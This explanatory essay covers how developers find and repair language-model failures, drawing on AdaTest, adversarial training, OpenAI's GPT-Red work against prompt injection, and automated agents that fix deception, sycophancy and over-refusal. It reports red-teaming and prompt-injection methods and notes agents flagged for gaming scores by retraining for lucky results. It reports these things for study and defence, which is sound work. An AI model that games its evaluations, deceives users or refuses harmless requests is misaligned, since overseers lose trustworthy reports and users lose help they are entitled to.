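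Chance can also make a repair look better than it is. Suppose a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time. If a tester draws one answer to each, about 100 prompts will fail. If the developer changes nothing and runs those 100 prompts again, about 90 will pass. The developer therefore has to run the old model again on the same held-out prompts as the repaired model, with several answers to each, and compare the two failure rates.

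A good description of the failure mode greatly reduces the number of inputs needed for the retest. If the repaired model passes 300 new inputs that fit the description, its failure rate on such inputs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. In the earlier example of invented refunds, only one message in 10,000 fits the description, so a tester would need three million random messages to get 300 that fit. Concentrated failures, such as those that nearly all involve the fraction 2/7, are good targets for repair for the same reason.

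Ordinary tasks need more queries, because a repair's side effects could appear in any of them. A million customer messages include about 100 that trigger an invented refund. Suppose a repair prevents all of these but also makes the model refuse one ordinary request in 1,000. It would replace about 100 invented refunds with about 1,000 wrong refusals. A test of 200 ordinary requests would have an 82% chance of missing the new problem.

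### Repairs that break something else

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) built an early version of this loop, called AdaTest. GPT-3 generates tests similar to existing tests on a topic, typically 25 to 150 at a time. The program runs the target model on all of them and shows a person the few that fail most clearly or come closest to failing. The person keeps the valid ones, and GPT-3 uses those to write the next batch. Once there are enough failures, the developer fine-tunes the target model on them and runs the tests again. The developer must be able to train the model to fix the failures, although black-box access is enough to find them.

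The retest matters because the first repair often overcorrects. One target model sorted sentences into positive, negative and neutral, and it wrongly labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After fine-tuning, it got those right but also labelled "I am against all deportations" as neutral. It had learned the shortcut that sentences about immigration are neutral. The next round of tests found the new failures, and a second round of fine-tuning fixed them.

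Ribeiro and Lundberg measured how often this happens with RoBERTa-Large, a text classifier with about 355 million parameters. They trained one version to recognise duplicate questions and another to judge sentiment. A version failed a topic if it got more than 20% of the topic's tests wrong. The first failed 22 of 53 topics and the second 11 of 39. For each of six topics per task, they took 50 repair examples from ready-made templates and separately collected others by running AdaTest for about three or four rounds, until new failures became hard to find. The AdaTest runs gave 42 to 56 examples on average. To stop the model from forgetting its original task, they mixed the repair examples with an equal amount of the original training data.

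AdaTest's examples nearly always fixed the chosen topics, and some others, without breaking any. The template examples often broke topics that the model had passed before. The table shows accuracy in percent after repairs on all six topics.

| Test | Before repair | Template examples | AdaTest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, from a harder source | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
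| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, from a harder source | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

On the harder questions, one repair lowered the model's score by more than 11 points and the other raised it by more than 9. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test of duplicate questions would have thought the two repairs equally good.

AdaTest's sentences were also more varied than the templates, which could explain some of the difference. But fine-tuning on only the first round of AdaTest examples also tended to make models worse on other topics, so the later rounds seem to matter.

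Fine-tuning a model on a failure also makes that failure unusable as a test, since the model has now been trained on the answer. AdaTest can write new tests cheaply, but a developer who relies on expensive human-written tests has to decide which ones to use for fine-tuning and which to keep for testing.

### Where to make the repair

Developers can make a repair in several places, which differ in cost and in how many inputs they reach.

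| Repair | What it takes | What it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on found failures | Access to train the model, and a short training run | Similar inputs that nobody tested, if the model learns the right lesson | Shortcuts and excessive refusals |
| Changing the training data | A short run for added examples, or a very expensive one to train again from the start | The same, plus later models trained on the data | New data may change behaviour very little |
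| Editing particular weights or activations | White-box access, with little or no training | Every answer that depends on the edited part | Side effects that are hard to predict |
| Filtering outside the model | Black-box access, and one run of the filter per answer | Only failures that the filter recognises | Blocks good answers and leaves the model unchanged |

How well a filter works depends on whether the model fails because of the input or by chance. Suppose a filter catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and the program draws a new answer for each flagged one. If the model gives bad advice about two medicines by chance, one time in 10,000, the new answer will almost always be good. The failure rate falls to about one in 200,000, with 1% more queries.

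The same filter can do harm when the input always causes the failure. Every new answer to the refund message contains another invented refund, which the filter may miss. If its misses are independent, an invented refund gets through within 14 tries more than half the time. Stopping at the first flagged answer would let one through only 5% of the time. The program should therefore give up after a few tries and refuse, or pass the message to a person.

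### A filter for violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to make a filter that would almost never miss a failure. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters continued short stories, and a classifier with 304 million parameters was meant to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. The researchers improved the classifier by adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and then training it on them.

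These examples came from three rounds of collection. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested word changes. The tool relied partly on the classifier's gradients, so it needed white-box access. The three rounds added about 18,900 training examples.

After adversarial training, the average time contractors needed to find a miss rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. On 100,033 ordinary story passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury, the classifier missed two injuries before the training and two after it.

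These two misses don't rule out a moderate improvement, because distinguishing a failure rate of 2 in 100,000 from 1 in 100,000 would take roughly a million labelled passages. But the goal was a filter with no failures that anyone could find, and by that standard the project clearly failed. Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the team "fell well short". After the paper came out, a colleague took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% chance of containing an injury.

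Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples rather than injuries in general. Most of those examples were borderline, because the contractors had to get the classifier's score as low as possible while still describing an injury. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same tricks. Ziegler recommended training on the worst failures and updating the model much more often.

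The filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. For stories this hardly mattered, because the program could write another continuation and raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. During story generation the filter rejected 50% to 60% of continuations, so each accepted one took 2 to 2.5 attempts on average. A chatbot that discarded a quarter of its good answers would be much less useful, especially for questions with only one right answer.

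### Larger models learn from fewer failures

The classifier's small size was probably part of the problem. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied how model size affects adversarial training. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion, all on simple classification tasks such as spotting spam. A white-box search added a short string of tokens to each input to make the model give the wrong answer. In each round, the researchers ran this search on 200 examples, then trained the model on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones.

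On several tasks, five rounds cut the search's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute in total. If a model with ten times the parameters needs half as many rounds, it still uses five times the compute.

Most of that compute goes into finding failures. For the largest Pythia model, the paper's settings imply roughly 4 to 5 million runs over five rounds if no search stops early. Training used 5,000 examples, which take about as much compute as 15,000 runs. The search therefore used about 300 times as much compute as the training, so reducing the search's compute would reduce the repair's total almost in proportion.

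Larger models also generalized better. During training, the added tokens always came at the end of the text. When the researchers put them 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their new robustness, while some of the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model kept much of its robustness when the tokens came at the start. A developer who retested only with tokens at the end would have missed that the models were still vulnerable to tokens elsewhere.

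Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. It is uncertain whether adversarial training can keep up with attackers. On the spam task, when the developer doubled the compute for adversarial training, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling their own compute. But as the models grew, attacks needed more compute relative to defence. Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues.

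### Training the tester and the target together

If a developer trains a model on a fixed set of failures, the test-writing model that found them soon goes out of date. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that training an attacker and a defender separately makes each overfit to the other's flaws. It proposes training one model to play both roles and improve at both together.

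OpenAI has used a related method at a much larger scale to protect its models against prompt injections. These are instructions that someone plants in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to find and patch such failures in its browser agent.

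In July 2026, *GPT-Red* described a stronger version. OpenAI trained a test-writing model, also called GPT-Red, at the same time as a varied group of defender models. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting and still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new kinds of failure. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write training inputs for GPT-5.6.

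The training used as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a general text predictor into a useful assistant. OpenAI has not disclosed the number of queries or the size of any of the models. Testing a model with GPT-Red requires only the model's responses, but using the results to train the model requires full access to it.

On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Other differences between the two models may explain some of that improvement. OpenAI also tested general abilities and checked for excessive refusals, since a model that does less is harder to attack. It reported that normal capabilities were unaffected, but published no scores for these checks in the announcement.

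GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is a favorable test, because the model had trained on GPT-Red's inputs. According to The Decoder, about 3.8% of a stronger group of prompt injections succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success at the 3.8% rate and a 5% chance at the 0.05% rate.

### Automated researchers

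AI agents can now do much of the work of deciding how to use a set of failures to fix a model. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. The agent did better than methods that don't adapt to their own results.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a much broader test, run as part of an Anthropic programme. The test covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy and violations of privacy. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a fix. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received its scores. It could also see what the other agents had tried. The agents couldn't copy answers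 from a stronger model, and a separate program checked their code for violations.

The target models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the agents could train and edit them freely. Each method was tested on three to five safety benchmarks of about 200 questions each, plus 700 questions on general abilities. Testing 150 methods therefore takes roughly 200,000 to 250,000 queries per failure.

The score for a benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves. If $s_0$ is the original model's score, $s$ the repaired model's score and 1 a perfect score, it is

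$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which favors repairs that work on every benchmark. A repair that achieves 80%, 80% and 1% on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%.

The best repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary. But picking the highest score from about 150 methods makes the winner look better than it is. If every method were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was. Of the 39 methods that the researchers flagged as cheating, 26 relied on this kind of luck, training the same model again for another chance at a higher score.

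A benchmark that the agents never saw is therefore better evidence. For all ten failures, the top-ranked repair beat the original model on this benchmark. The repairs also did better in nearly all the open-ended audits with Petri, in which another model invents scenarios and talks to the target for up to five turns.

### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose repairs. The 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per proposal. The agents' best repair beat the best human proposal every time. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the proposals of six researchers closed an average of 20%. The agents' best repair had a much smaller lead over the best human proposal, 20% according to Anthropic's summary.

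The people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents could learn from dozens of earlier results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. A fairer test would let people run experiments too. The agents' cost advantage is clearer. At about $4 an hour each, five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips used to train the models. One eight-hour human proposal cost up to $1,200.

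Giving the agents a human proposal to start from didn't help. In 30 runs with such a proposal and 30 without, the results were about the same.

### Repairs that fit one benchmark

The held-out results depended on starting with several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the team's best repair closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same repair closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

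They repeated this with harmful requests, using three teams, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its winning repair made almost no difference on average on tests the team hadn't seen. A developer who repairs a model with failures from a single search could easily have the same problem. Using failures from several sources, such as an adaptive search, a trained test-writing model and real use, would make it harder for a repair to succeed by learning the quirks of one source.

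### What the agents changed

About 56% of the 1,601 proposed methods relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good answers. Another 28% used preference training, in which it learns to favor the better of two answers. Most methods also included a step meant to keep the model close to its original behavior, such as mixing in ordinary instructions.

Changing the training data was not enough to repair sycophancy in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Chen and colleagues ran the search again with limits on what the agents could change:

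| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with public data only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any data they could make | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation trains the model to match its own better answers. For sycophancy, the model first answers a question without any pressure from the user. It then learns to give each token about the same probability when the user pushes for a different answer. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, one version minimises

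$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid \text{question with pressure}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid \text{question alone})\big)$$

where KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Matching whole distributions gives the model more information than copying a single answer. Each row of the table comes from one run on one kind of failure, so the small difference between the first two rows may be due to chance.

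Most of the unrestricted methods also used activation steering. This adds a direction $v$, which stands for a behaviour, to the model's activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The agents mostly steered the model away from sycophancy to produce better answers, then trained it on those answers, so the final model needed no steering.

Some repairs were limited to particular weights. One repair for deception trained only the attention parts of the roughly 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, in the hope of preserving the facts stored in the feed-forward parts. For harmful requests, the agents combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction in the activations associated with refusing. Chen and colleagues didn't test these edits separately, so it is unclear how much the edits add to fine-tuning.

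More training data didn't generally help either. For seven of the ten failures, the number of examples had little or no link to the score. A developer with a few hundred varied failures may therefore gain more by trying other training methods than by collecting thousands more examples.

### The price in helpfulness

The repairs left most general abilities intact but seem to have made the models worse at following instructions. On a benchmark of 200 instructions, such as keeping an answer to a certain length, the scores fell after all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues accepted these repairs because each drop was within the margin of error. With so few questions, their check could reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If a repair had no effect, its score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and ten falls in a row would have a chance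 of about one in 1,000. (This treats the ten results as independent, although some of them share a baseline.)

Smaller side effects take far more queries to detect. Detecting a drop from 70% to 68% at two standard errors would take about 4,200 questions per model if the two models answered different questions, and fewer if they answered the same ones.

Excessive refusals were the main obstacle when the agents tried to repair ten kinds of failure at once in larger models. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B. Each agent had eight H100 chips, so at $2.50 an hour per chip, a week's work by twelve agents costs about $40,000. Every repaired version went through 548 Petri conversations, for a total of about 186,000 with the smaller model and 124,000 with the larger one.

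Both models improved on all ten kinds of failure, but the versions with the highest safety scores also refused more harmless requests, so the researchers rejected those versions. The table shows what share of the gap two versions of GLM-4-32B closed on five of the ten kinds of failure.

| Kind of failure | Best accepted version | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| Help with harmful tasks | 9% | 43% |
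| Self-harm | 13% | 58% |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 17% | 65% |
| Deception | 23% | 49% |
| Child safety | 38% | 31% |

The limit on excessive refusals was strict, at 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The rejected version scored 1.87. Some developers might accept a little more refusal in exchange for such a large gain in safety, but they should first look at which requests the model refuses, because the average can be this low even if the model constantly refuses a small group of users.

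### Developing repairs on small models

Chen and colleagues tested whether their repairs worked on larger models by applying each one to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original target. The gain on the held-out benchmark carried over for all ten failures. They retrained each larger model with the same method rather than reusing weights. Retraining probably helps, because most of the methods build their training examples from the target model's own answers and so adjust to each new model.

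A developer can therefore search for a repair on a small model and try only the best candidates on a large one. Suppose the large model has 100 billion parameters and the small one has 7 billion, so each training run on the large one uses about 14 times as much compute. Trying 150 repairs on the large model would take as much compute as about 2,100 small runs. Trying all 150 on the small model and the best five on the large one would take as much as about 220 small runs, or roughly a tenth as much.

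It makes sense to carry several candidate repairs forward. In Petri audits for deception, the repair in the middle of the ranking appeared about as safe as the winner. The repair near the bottom did worse than no repair, even though its benchmark score had improved slightly.

The step from 7 billion to 100 billion parameters is about three times larger than any in these tests, and the larger models in them can't have had more than about 33 billion. Howe and colleagues give some reason for optimism, since larger models needed fewer examples and generalized further from them. But they also found that adversarial training with randomly chosen tokens gave small models some protection against the stronger search and large ones much less. A repair based on easy failures could therefore look effective on a small model and do little for the target.

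If only the large model has a failure, a developer may have to work out the repair on that model. Chen and colleagues tried this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model of undisclosed size, before it had been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of ten kinds of failure, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

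The agent could change only the training data, and doing that had done little to reduce sycophancy in the 2-billion-parameter model. The two experiments used different tests, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some safety training, so it is unclear why the results differed. A developer who sees a repair fail on a small model shouldn't assume it would also fail on a large one.

Chen and colleagues didn't test whether repairs last after extensive further training on other tasks. Developers should therefore keep the held-out failures and test every new version on them.
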